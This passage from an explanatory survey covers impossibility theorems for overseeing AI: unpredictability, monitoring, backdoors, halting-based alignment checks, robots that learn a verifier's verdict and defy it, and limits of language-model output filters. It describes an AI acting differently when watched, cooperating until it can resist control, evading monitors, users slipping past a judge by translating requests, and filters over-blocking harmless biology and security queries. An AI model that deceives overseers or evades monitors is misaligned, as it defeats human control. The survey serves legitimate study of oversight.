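CSER's reply also applies at this level, because engineers can choose the update rule too. They could, for example, allow an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a fixed, finite system, and that the theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. But developers who let a system change freely may not know enough about its possible successors to prove anything useful about them.

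### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if its final goals are known. His argument doesn't rely on the halting problem. If a person could make such predictions, they could act on them to make the same decisions as the system, and would therefore be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

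The argument depends on what "smarter" means. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the argument as proven but not rigorous and question the definition of "superhuman". They mark the containment theorem as proven, without qualification. The argument also applies only to unaided people. Someone with a copy of a deterministic system, the same inputs and a faster computer could predict the system's next action by running the copy.

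Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions about such systems and can make AI safer, but he concludes that unpredictability means "100% safe AI" will never be possible. That conclusion requires a further step, from the claim that nobody can predict every action to the claim that nobody can be sure every action will be harmless.

Chess shows why this step is doubtful. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat ordinary players.

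*Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, sharpens the contrast with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer finds the two players equally hard to predict at every move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When a move surprises the observer, it is probably a good one they had overlooked if Deep Blue made it, or a blunder if RandomBlue did.

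An observer can therefore forecast that Deep Blue will win from knowing that it chooses moves in order to win and is good at doing so, without forecasting the moves themselves. An overseer who doesn't know an AI's goal can't make this kind of forecast. If the goal is harmful, the same reasoning implies that the AI will succeed in doing harm.

Knowing the goal also doesn't reveal the side effects. Yampolskiy points out that many paths lead to any desired state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. A chess program has few opportunities for side effects. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board. The novice can rule this out because the program isn't connected to anything that could do it.

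That confidence weakens as those connections multiply. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that can never beat a competent human within the rules. If it could reach the internet by using its own transistors as a radio transmitter, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent. So an overseer can sometimes rule out harmful actions without predicting the system's other actions, but only by limiting what the system can do or by knowing a great deal about how it chooses.

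### Predicting new capabilities

In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that monitoring advanced AI is also impossible. The paper's definition of monitoring is more demanding than the one used in computer security, because it requires an observer to accurately predict dangerous capabilities and unsafe effects and intervene before they occur. A security monitor can block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting anything.

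Yampolskiy offers several separate arguments of varying strength. Some are practical, such as that people react much more slowly than computers, and that users may discover an ability of a large model only when someone happens to give it the right input. Critics have replied that such abilities often begin to appear in smaller models, where researchers can measure them. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with abilities that nobody thinks to test for.

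Another argument is that a system may behave differently when it is observed. Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests, and an AI might similarly cooperate until it had enough power to resist control. This is a strong objection to relying on past behaviour, but a weaker one to relying on a monitor that stays in place and controls every relevant action, unless the AI can disable or evade it.

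Yampolskiy also appeals to *computational irreducibility*, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to carry out every step. This would prevent an observer from forecasting the whole process faster than it runs, but not from checking each step as it happens. Some large-scale features may also be predictable. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simplified models that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems without tracking the details.

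Goldwasser and colleagues made the argument closest to a theorem. They showed that someone who trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can change the classifier's answer by altering the input slightly. In the strongest version, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor, even with full access to the code. Unlike the halting theorem, this result limits only efficient methods, and it applies when an untrusted party has trained the model.

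Most of the other arguments rely on analogies, for instance with the observer effect and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Together they give reasons to expect surprises from advanced AI, but they don't prove that no monitor could prevent a specified kind of action.

### Systems aligned by construction

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), combines the impossibility theorem with CSER's point about choosing programs. The journal version (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. In both versions, a model is aligned if a *judge* approves its output for every possible input. The judge is a total program that takes an input and an output and either approves or disapproves.

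No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned in this sense, because a model could run any proposed verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

Melo and colleagues then show that developers can avoid the problem by starting with a finite set of components they have proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations they have proved to preserve alignment. Each resulting system has a finite description of how it was assembled, so a computer can list them all, even if there are infinitely many. Every system on the list is aligned, though the list will leave out some aligned systems.

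One such operation adds a filter to any model that always halts:

1. Run the model on the input until it stops.
2. Give the input and the output to the judge.
3. If the judge approves, release the output. Otherwise, release a stock answer that the judge is known to approve for that input.

The combined system is aligned whatever the original model does. Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its raw output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, a final step can force it into that range. The filter increases the running time and, whenever it replaces an answer, may make the result less useful.

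### Guaranteed halting and its limits

The filter works only if the model stops, because the judge can't assess an output that the model never finishes. A single pass through a neural network always stops, but a language model makes many passes, adding a piece of text each time, until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Nothing guarantees that it will produce this marker, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent adds another loop by calling the model repeatedly, and that loop can run forever even if every call ends. The judge may also approve each output separately without assessing what the whole sequence does.

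Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A counter outside the model can enforce this by ending the run. They also suggest building the limit into the model, or adding to its objective a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward.

The penalty gives a weaker guarantee than the counter. It makes stopping the best choice for a system that pursues the stated objective, but whether a trained model does so is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer. An external counter works regardless of the model's goals, as long as the model can't interfere with it.

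Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. As shown earlier, some questions about programs that always halt are undecidable if the inputs can be arbitrarily long. Their own decidable example fixes the input length at L bits, so a checker can test all 2^L cases. To check an agent this way, one would have to limit everything it can read during a run, as well as the number of steps.

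The number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. Melo and colleagues propose limits such as 2^80 cases, which a computer testing a billion billion cases per second could finish in two weeks, but a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. For some networks, a checker can group inputs that the network processes in the same simple way, which may be much faster than testing each one.

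Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Finiteness makes it possible to check a particular system, but the theorem shows that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. The proof translates a machine's rules into a logical statement that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the machine halts. Confirming that no finite structure satisfies the statement would therefore confirm that the machine never halts.

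This objection matters if a system can keep growing, because checking today's version establishes nothing about larger ones. It doesn't affect a system whose memory and inputs have a fixed limit that the system can't remove. Such a system has only finitely many configurations, so a check can in principle cover them all.

Even a feasible check might show that the system is misaligned. Melo and colleagues stress that decidability is only a starting point, and that the same construction could produce a provably *misaligned* system by replacing approved outputs with rejected ones. They also leave open how to write a judge that captures what people want. A user might bypass an imperfect judge by translating a forbidden request into a form it accepts, then translating the answer back.

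## Systems that never stop and react to their observer

A filter can check a program's answer once the program has finished, but a robot, or an AI agent that runs continuously, never finishes. While it is switched on, it repeatedly receives an input, responds within a fixed time and waits for the next input.

Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover systems that run forever and react to their observer. Its proof constructs a program that first simulates some machine M and does nothing else until M halts, which may never happen. A robot that has to respond to every input on time can't wait like that. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the theorem "applies directly" to interactive agents because a simulator can compute an agent's history of interaction, so the agent corresponds to a computable function. But Rice's theorem is about the class of all programs. A question that is undecidable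 for that class may be decidable for a smaller one, such as programs that always respond on time, so the robot case needs a separate proof.

Interactive systems can also observe their overseer and change their behaviour in response, a problem unrelated to halting. The earliest results on this problem concern physics and economics.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), David Wolpert asked whether a computer could correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it. He proved that no two computers can each reliably predict the other. Suppose that two computers must each display 0 or 1 by noon. The first predicts the second's digit and displays the same digit, while the second predicts the first's digit and displays the opposite. If both predictions were right, the two digits would have to be both the same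 and different, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

The proof assumes that someone can choose the settings of the two computers independently. It assumes nothing about their speed or memory, so it holds even for computers that are infinitely fast, can solve the halting problem or receive the right answer in advance. It also applies to a single computer if the universe could contain a copy of it, because the computer can't reliably answer every question about the copy.

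Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gave a simpler version that needs only one computer. Suppose the computer displays "yes" or "no" at noon, in a universe where each state has exactly one past and one future. Let H be the set of midnight states that follow from all the possible noon states in which the display reads "yes". The computer must predict whether the universe will be outside H at midnight. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be in H, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

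The general proof starts with the set U of possible histories of the universe. A *device* consists of two functions on U: the setup X(u), which describes how someone has configured the device in history u, and the conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ be a feature of the universe that is either 1 or −1. The device *infers* Γ if it can correctly answer both "is Γ equal to 1?" and "is Γ equal to −1?". That requires one setup that guarantees Y = Γ and another that guarantees Y = −Γ. No device infers its own conclusion, because if Γ is Y, the second setup would have to guarantee Y = −Y.

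Nothing in this proof refers to computation, so an oracle doesn't help. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limits would hold even if signals could travel faster than light.

Wolpert also notes that these limits are often irrelevant in practice. For any particular feature of the universe, there is a device that can infer it. Predictions can also take account of their own effects. A heating controller might forecast that a room will reach 20 degrees and act on the forecast, which helps make it true. The problem arises only when the response to a prediction makes it false.

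### Players who learn about each other

In a competitive game, each player has a reason to make the other's predictions false. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use the game of matching pennies. Every day, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a prize, and otherwise A buys B one. The prize is an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the outcome. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

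Suppose B's past moves lead A to expect tails. A will play tails in order to match. If B is good at predicting A, B will foresee this and play heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The players can both predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, B must satisfy

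0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

where u is the value B places on each outcome. Foster and Young assume that these values are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts. Only finitely many predictions are possible at any point in the game, so the probability that the two sides are exactly equal is zero. At least one player therefore predicts badly in every round.

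James Jordan had used this kind of argument for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead and may use any learning rule. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is roughly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves, then with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities doesn't shrink to zero.

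Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use. Similarly, Solomonoff's predictor needs the correct program to be among its candidates. John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet in games like this one. For instance, A might assume that B tosses a biased coin and try to learn the bias. But if B reasons the same way about A, B will almost always have a best move and play it with certainty, so B's actual strategy isn't among those A considers.

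Someone who only watches the game may predict it better than the players can. If each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, these frequencies settle in the long run, and a spectator could forecast them. Prediction is harder for the players because acting on a prediction gives the opponent information about it.

### A forecast that changes the experiment

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, show how to produce Wolpert's limit in a laboratory with finite resources. Their predictor reads the full description of an experiment and forecasts, by a fixed deadline, which bit the experiment will record. For any such predictor, they construct an experiment that works as follows:

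1. The controller obtains a description of the whole experiment, including itself, by the same method that lets a program use its own source code.
2. It runs the predictor on this description.
3. It makes the experiment record the opposite bit.

If the predictor runs in polynomial time, so does the experiment. Wani and colleagues propose a version with a single photon in an interferometer, a device that splits the photon's path in two and then recombines it. One setting sends the photon to the first detector, and another sends it to the second. The controller runs the predictor and picks the setting that contradicts the prediction, while a delay line keeps the photon in flight until the setting is ready. A classical computer could produce the same contradiction, since it doesn't depend on quantum mechanics.

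Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help, because the controller receives the actual guess and does the opposite. The predictor is then always wrong, whereas the randomised predictors described earlier are wrong only half the time.

The theorem shows only that each predictor fails on some specially constructed experiment, so predictors may still do well on ordinary ones. Wani and colleagues describe a condition that rules out their construction. A controller is "Gödel-safe" if no information derived from the description of the current run can reach a control that affects that run's result. The forecast may still be logged or influence later runs, and the controller may still respond to sensor readings. Existing systems for real-time quantum error correction meet this condition because they calculate corrections from measurements and don't analyse their own programs. Being Gödel-safe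 removes one cause of failure but doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor exists.

### Robots as streams of interactions

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a version of Rice's theorem for systems that never stop. In their model, a robot endlessly repeats a cycle in which it reads its input, executes at most a fixed number of instructions and produces an output, which may be *nil* (no action). Each pair of input and output is an *interaction*. An endless sequence of interactions is a *stream*, and the robot's behaviour is the set of all streams it can produce in response to the inputs it might encounter.

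A property is a set of permitted streams, and a robot satisfies it if every stream the robot can produce is permitted. For a self-driving car, the permitted streams might be those in which the car always obeys the traffic rules.

An *idle* robot always outputs nil. All idle robots behave identically, but they can differ internally. One might simulate a machine M, a few steps per cycle, and detect whether M has halted. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that an idle robot can be combined with any other robot in two ways:

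- **Delay:** the combined robot idles while it simulates M. If M halts, it starts to behave like the other robot.
- **Cut-off:** the combined robot behaves like the other robot while it simulates M. If M halts, it idles for ever.

Both combinations respond on time in every cycle, whether or not M ever halts.

In Rice's theorem, a delay is invisible because a program's table doesn't record how long each answer took. In a stream, every idle cycle is visible, so a delay could affect whether the robot satisfies the property. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore consider only *regular* properties, which meet two conditions:

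1. If a stream is forbidden, it is still forbidden after any finite period of idling is added at the start.
2. If a stream in which the robot always idles is forbidden, it is still forbidden after any finite period of activity is added at the start.

The property "never opens the safe" is regular, but "does nothing in the first ten cycles" is not, because any stream that starts with ten idle cycles satisfies it, whatever comes later. The second property is also decidable, since a checker can run the robot for ten cycles on every possible sequence of inputs.

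### Hiding a simulation inside a robot

By the theorem, if a regular property holds for some robots and not for others, no procedure can decide for every robot program whether it holds. The proof has two cases.

Suppose first that idle robots satisfy the property, as they do with "never opens the safe". Choose a robot that violates it, and use the delay to combine this robot with a simulation of M. If M never halts, the combined robot idles forever and satisfies the property. If M halts, the combined robot then behaves like the violator, which can produce a forbidden stream. By the first condition, that stream is still forbidden when an idle period precedes it.

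If idle robots violate the property, as they do with "answers every request eventually", we apply the cut-off to a robot that satisfies it. If M never halts, the combined robot keeps answering requests. If M halts, the combined robot stops answering, and by the second condition it violates the property despite its earlier good behaviour.

In both cases, the combined robot satisfies the property exactly when M never halts. A procedure that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The set of programs that satisfy the property isn't even confirmable, because no procedure can confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts.

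The proof also assumes that, after M halts, the environment can still present the inputs that lead to a violation. If a car could break a rule only on its first day, for example, it would never break the rule if M took longer than a day to halt.

The two conditions are sufficient for undecidability but not necessary. The property "makes at least one backup" fails the second condition, because a robot that makes one early backup and then idles forever still has the property. It is still undecidable, since a robot could idle while it simulates M and make a backup only if M halts.

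An earlier report, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), used a similar construction. Its robot simulates 100 steps of M per cycle and switches to forbidden actions if M halts. The robot must have unlimited memory because the simulation may need more and more space. In the 2022 version, a robot with limited memory can instead leave the simulation to a computer "in the cloud", which reports back if M halts.

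### A verifier whose verdict the robot can learn

The results so far concern a verifier that only reads the robot's program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider one that can test the robot. The verifier has the complete program, chooses the robot's inputs for as long as it likes, and must eventually decide whether the robot always satisfies the property. It may use any deterministic method, including one that no computer could carry out. The robot can detect when the verifier has stopped and which answer it gave.

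No such verifier is always right about a regular property that some robots satisfy and others don't. For the property "never opens the safe", the proof uses a robot that opens the safe if the verifier answers yes and otherwise idles forever. A yes is wrong because the robot then opens the safe, and a no is wrong because the robot never opens it.

The second case requires the verifier to be consistent. If it answers no about a robot in one test, it must answer no in every test of that robot. Otherwise, the verifier might answer yes in another test and the robot might then open the safe, which would make the first "no" correct.

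The verifier has no correct answer, because whichever answer it gives becomes false. Lack of information isn't the cause, since the program it reads specifies that the robot will open the safe after a yes, and a second observer who knew how the verifier worked could predict what would happen. A wrong no is less serious than a wrong yes, because it rejects a robot that then does no harm. The verifier can therefore remain sound by answering no and giving up some permissiveness.

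### Judging a message before the robot sends it

The 2021 report examines whether an observer could at least judge a single action as it happens. It covers robots that send each other instructions. For example, when one robot faces a version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma in which every option harms someone, another robot might tell it to go left or right. Suppose the observer considers "go left" ethical and "go right" unethical, whichever robots are involved.

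The observer has a module that takes the programs of both robots, the receiver's internal state and the situation, and answers whether the sender's instruction will be ethical. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann design a robot A that can use this module too. When A is about to send an instruction to a robot B in this situation, it does the following:

1. It reads B's program and checks that it is no longer than its own.
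2. It runs the module to find out whether a robot with B's program would send an ethical instruction to another robot with the same program, in the same state and situation.
3. If the module answers yes, A sends "go right". If the module answers no, A sends "go left".

Now let A meet a second robot that also runs A's program. A then queries the module with the same question the observer would ask about A. If the module returns yes, A sends the unethical instruction, and if it returns no, A sends the ethical one. A doesn't need to reproduce its own source code, because it can read the same code from the other robot.

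The step from B to A works because, in the listed situations, the sender's instruction can depend only on its own program and on the receiver's program, state and situation. If the instruction also depended on the sender's internal state, the module would need that information too.

This proof doesn't use the halting problem. It works for robots with limited memory, provided that the module needs no more time and memory than the robot has. The module may use any deterministic method, as long as the robot can consult it.

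The theorem rules out a module that *predicts* the instruction from the robot's program while the robot can still change what it will send. It doesn't establish Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's broader conclusion that observers can't rely on an "ethical governor", a mechanism that guarantees that robots always interact ethically. Like the monitors described earlier, a gate between the two robots doesn't need to predict what A will do next. It could wait until A has sent "go right" and then stop the message. That is easy in this example because the definition of the property specifies which of the two instructions is ethical.

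### What each theorem needs

| Theorem | What the system must be able to do | Overseers that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, reading the program | Simulate any machine, or get the result from an outside computer | Any procedure that decides the property for all robots |
| Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, testing the robot | Learn the verdict and act on it | Any deterministic, consistent verifier, computable or not |
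| Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, judging one instruction | Consult the module and read the other robot's program | Any deterministic module that the robot can afford to use |
| Wani and colleagues, forecasting one result | Run the predictor on its own description before the result is fixed | Any predictor with a deadline |

If the robot can't learn the overseer's answer, the last three proofs no longer work, but the first still does, because its hidden simulation doesn't involve the overseer. Keeping the answer secret may also be difficult. If only approved robots go into service, a robot in service can infer that it passed. If the overseer is a known algorithm, a robot with enough time and memory can run its own copy to find the answer.

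Limiting the robot's memory has the opposite effect. Without help from an outside computer, a robot with fixed memory can't simulate every machine, so the first proof fails. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question becomes decidable if finite automata can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. But the robot needs very little memory to react to a verdict, so the second theorem still holds. The third holds only for modules that the robot can use, so it doesn't cover a module that needs far more computing power than any robot has, unless the robots can consult it remotely.

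Knowing every situation the robot might meet doesn't help by itself. The first theorem already assumes a finite set of possible inputs, and a robot that receives the same input in every cycle can still change its behaviour when M halts. The third theorem holds even if there is only one situation. Knowing the situations does help if the robot's response depends only on the current situation, because a checker can then test each situation once.

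Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest avoiding the problem with rules that leave no room for conflicting opinions, such as always putting the passengers' survival first in a trolley problem. This doesn't seem to be enough, because a robot that can send the forbidden instruction may still send it, however clear the rule is. The property therefore still holds for some possible actions and not for others. Their other suggestion, to limit the programs that robots may run, is more promising. If no permitted program can send "go right", robot A can't contradict the module.

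## Filters on what a language model writes

A gate can stop a robot from sending "go right" because the forbidden message is written into the rule. Rules for language models usually concern what a text means or what someone could do with it, such as "no malicious software". In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call these rules semantic, and call rules such as "no word from this list" syntactic. They studied filters that release a permitted output unchanged and replace any other with a stock answer such as "I am unable to answer".

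Because language models can write programs, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs. If a rule permits some program behaviours and forbids others, no filter can judge every such output correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited, but point to virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too.

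### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues found a condition that covers every kind of rule. They model a language model as a *generator*, a total program that takes a prompt and a *seed*, which fixes its random choices, and returns a text. A generator is *full* if every finite text is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A *policy* is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and the guard, which sees both the prompt and the output, must be a total program. The central theorem is:

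*For a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.*

If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run the decision procedure. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. Then the following procedure decides whether the policy forbids any given text w:

1. Run the generator on every pair of prompt and seed in turn until one pair produces w. The search always ends because the generator is full.
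2. Give the guard w together with the prompt from that pair.
3. If the guard blocks w, the policy forbids it. If the guard passes w, the policy permits it.

The search is necessary because an exact guard only has to classify an output correctly if the generator could produce it from the given prompt. The guard may misclassify w when w is paired with a prompt that never leads to it.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. Suppose the procedure above, run with some guard, gave the wrong answer for only finitely many texts. Adding a table of those texts with the right answers would then give a procedure that decides the policy. So a developer who fixes a guard one mistake at a time always has infinitely many left to fix. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them, and a permissive guard must likewise pass infinitely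 many forbidden texts.

Using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't change this, because the condition depends only on the policy. The filter Melo and colleagues propose can be exact because they define alignment by the verdicts of a judge that always answers, which makes their policy decidable.

Fullness is a strong assumption, and unlimited memory alone doesn't guarantee it. But exact guards can be impossible even if the generator isn't full. For rules about programs, it is enough that the generator can write all the simulate-then-act programs from the proof of Rice's theorem.

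Amer and colleagues show that a generator that writes only permitted texts, and so needs no guard, has a similar limitation. If the permitted texts don't form a confirmable set, there are infinitely many permitted texts that the generator can never write. A computer can list everything the generator might write by trying all prompts and seeds. If the list left out only finitely many permitted texts, adding them would give a procedure that confirms every permitted text, but no such procedure exists when the set isn't confirmable.

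### Three policies

| Policy | Does an exact guard exist? | Can a procedure confirm that a text is forbidden? | Can a procedure confirm that a text is permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase from a given list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No false statement of arithmetic | No | No | No |
| No program that opens the safe when run | No | Yes, by running the program until it opens the safe | No |

A finite automaton can check whether a text contains any phrase from a banned list by reading the text once. It can also enforce some rules about context, such as allowing a word only when a particular word follows it. A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets are correctly nested, but this is still decidable, so a more powerful program can check it without error.

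Even for a single banned phrase, however, no procedure can determine from its code whether each possible guard is sound. For any machine M, one can write a guard that passes a text only if M halts within as many steps as the text has characters. If M never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the guard passes every text of 1,000 characters or more, including some that contain the phrase, so it is unsound. A general test for soundness would therefore solve the halting problem. People can still prove that a particular guard is sound, and this is easy for a simple phrase-matcher.

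The second policy must forbid every false sentence about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and no true one. Goldbach's conjecture is such a sentence, so an exact guard would have to settle it. If a procedure could confirm every true sentence and no false one, a computer could list all the truths of arithmetic. That list would be a consistent set of axioms that settles every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. A procedure that confirms every falsehood and no truth is also impossible, because it could confirm that a sentence is true by confirming that its negation is false.

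A guard could still pass only the sentences it can prove within a time limit. If its axioms were true, every sentence it passed would be true, but it would block infinitely many other true sentences. If the subject is restricted to arithmetic with addition but not multiplication, truth is decidable, so an exact guard exists.

For the third policy, Amer and colleagues restate Rice's theorem in terms of traces, because a program can open the safe without ever returning a result. The earlier proof still works, since the constructed program performs no visible action while it simulates M. An exact guard is possible if every program the model writes halts within a number of steps computable from its text, because the guard can then run each program to the end. Requiring a particular format doesn't help if programs in that format can still compute any computable function.

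A text can also do harm through a person who follows it. Amer and colleagues consider an idealised reader who can receive any program as instructions and carry it out perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They prove that no exact guard exists for messages that lead this reader to a harmful action. They stress that the theorem would apply to a person only if that person followed instructions in this way, so it is not a theorem about persuasion.

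### Blocking an action or judging a text

Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors that can only stop a program. An exact monitor exists if and only if a computer can decide whether any given finite trace already breaks the rule. This fits Schneider's result that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

If an AI agent writes a program and runs it, a guard can't always tell from the program's text whether it will open the safe. As before, though, a monitor that can see and stop every action can be exact by blocking only the one that opens the safe.

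Now suppose the rule forbids the agent to *send* anyone a program that would open the safe. The agent writes the program one character at a time and then sends it. Each action is ordinary, and whether sending the file breaks the rule depends on its contents. The monitor has to judge the complete text before the agent sends it, so it has to answer the same undecidable question as a guard.

An exact monitor may still be possible later. If the computer that receives the program has its own monitor, that monitor can stop the program when it tries to open the safe. This would prevent the harm but not enforce the rule against sending the program. It also would not prevent harm that results from a person reading the text, unless a monitor can observe and stop what the person does next.

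### Guards that toss coins

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a guard built from one may give different verdicts on the same text. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy and a full generator, every randomised guard is wrong with probability at least ½ on some output, and so does no better on that output than a fair coin toss.

The proof turns a randomised guard into an ordinary one. Amer and colleagues assume that the guard always halts, however its coin tosses turn out. For any prompt and output, there are then only finitely many sequences of tosses, so a computer can try them all and calculate the exact probability that the guard blocks the output. If the randomised guard were wrong with probability below ½ on every output, an ordinary guard could always be right by blocking exactly the outputs that the randomised guard blocks with probability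 above ½. This is impossible for an undecidable policy. Since ordinary guards make infinitely many mistakes, the same construction shows that a randomised guard must be wrong with probability at least ½ on infinitely many outputs.

### Error rates in use

Real language models stop at a maximum length, so they are not full. Only finitely many forbidden texts fit within that limit, so an exact guard could in principle contain a list of them all. This assumes a policy is a fixed set of texts, so that whether a text is forbidden doesn't depend on who reads it.

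Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no procedure can take any length limit and construct the exact guard for it. Such a procedure could be used to judge any text by constructing the guard for that text's length. The proof doesn't show that the guard for a particular limit is impossible to find or takes a lot of computation. Listing every text is infeasible even at short lengths, because there are more than 10^143 strings of 100 characters that use only 26 letters and the space, but a rule with a simple pattern, such as a banned phrase, doesn't need a list.

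An exact filter can also exist but take too much computation to be practical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that some filters that exist in principle cannot be efficient under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem applies equally to rare and common texts, so it gives no lower limit on how often a guard errs in use. If a model's outputs follow a fixed probability distribution, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of them. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, and the 0.1% can be replaced with any other rate above zero. However, building one requires finding out which texts in the collection are permitted, and no single procedure can do that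 for every collection if the policy is undecidable.

Filters in use block very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter tested at the AI company Anthropic flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. So at most 0.05% of exchanges were wrongly flagged. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

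A low average error is also less reassuring when an attacker is looking for the guard's mistakes. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers get a forbidden output past the guard one time in 100, and each success causes at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. Amer and colleagues point out that this calculation applies to decidable policies too.

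In a June 2026 news release, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported a broader claim by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, who argues from Gödel's work that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat it. Taken literally, this can't be true of a guard that blocks every output, or of one that blocks exactly the outputs containing phrases on a banned list. The claim is more plausible when a guard has to enforce rules about meaning and still let useful answers through.

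### The cost of blocking more

Amer and colleagues argue that when a guard can't be exact, making it block more can itself be dangerous, because some harmless text is lost. That text might have contained a warning, a remedy, or an argument that exposed a fault in the policy. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that any of the infinitely many blocked texts are valuable, but they say nobody can assume that none are.

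The theorem rules out a sound guard that also passes every permitted text someone might need to avoid harm, if any permitted text could turn out to be needed. Such a guard would have to be exact, passing all permitted texts and no others. A sound guard that passes at least one text for each need may still be possible, because several texts can often serve the same need.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, analyse a related conflict as a game in which an AI gives advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. They prove that using such advice to help the defender involves a fundamental trade-off.

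According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. In August the company retrained the filter with more detailed rules, which reduced the number of diverted biology queries by about 85% in its tests. This suggests that most of the earlier blocking was due to that particular filter, not to any impossibility theorem.

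Filters produce some false alarms by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the filters block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a stricter filter added in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule such as "never output X" is badly written if X depends on meaning or effect, because no guard can be expected to enforce it exactly. They recommend that policies specify which errors are tolerable, how often, in what uses and against what kinds of attacker, and who will review the cases the guard gets wrong.

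## Human judgement and other external input

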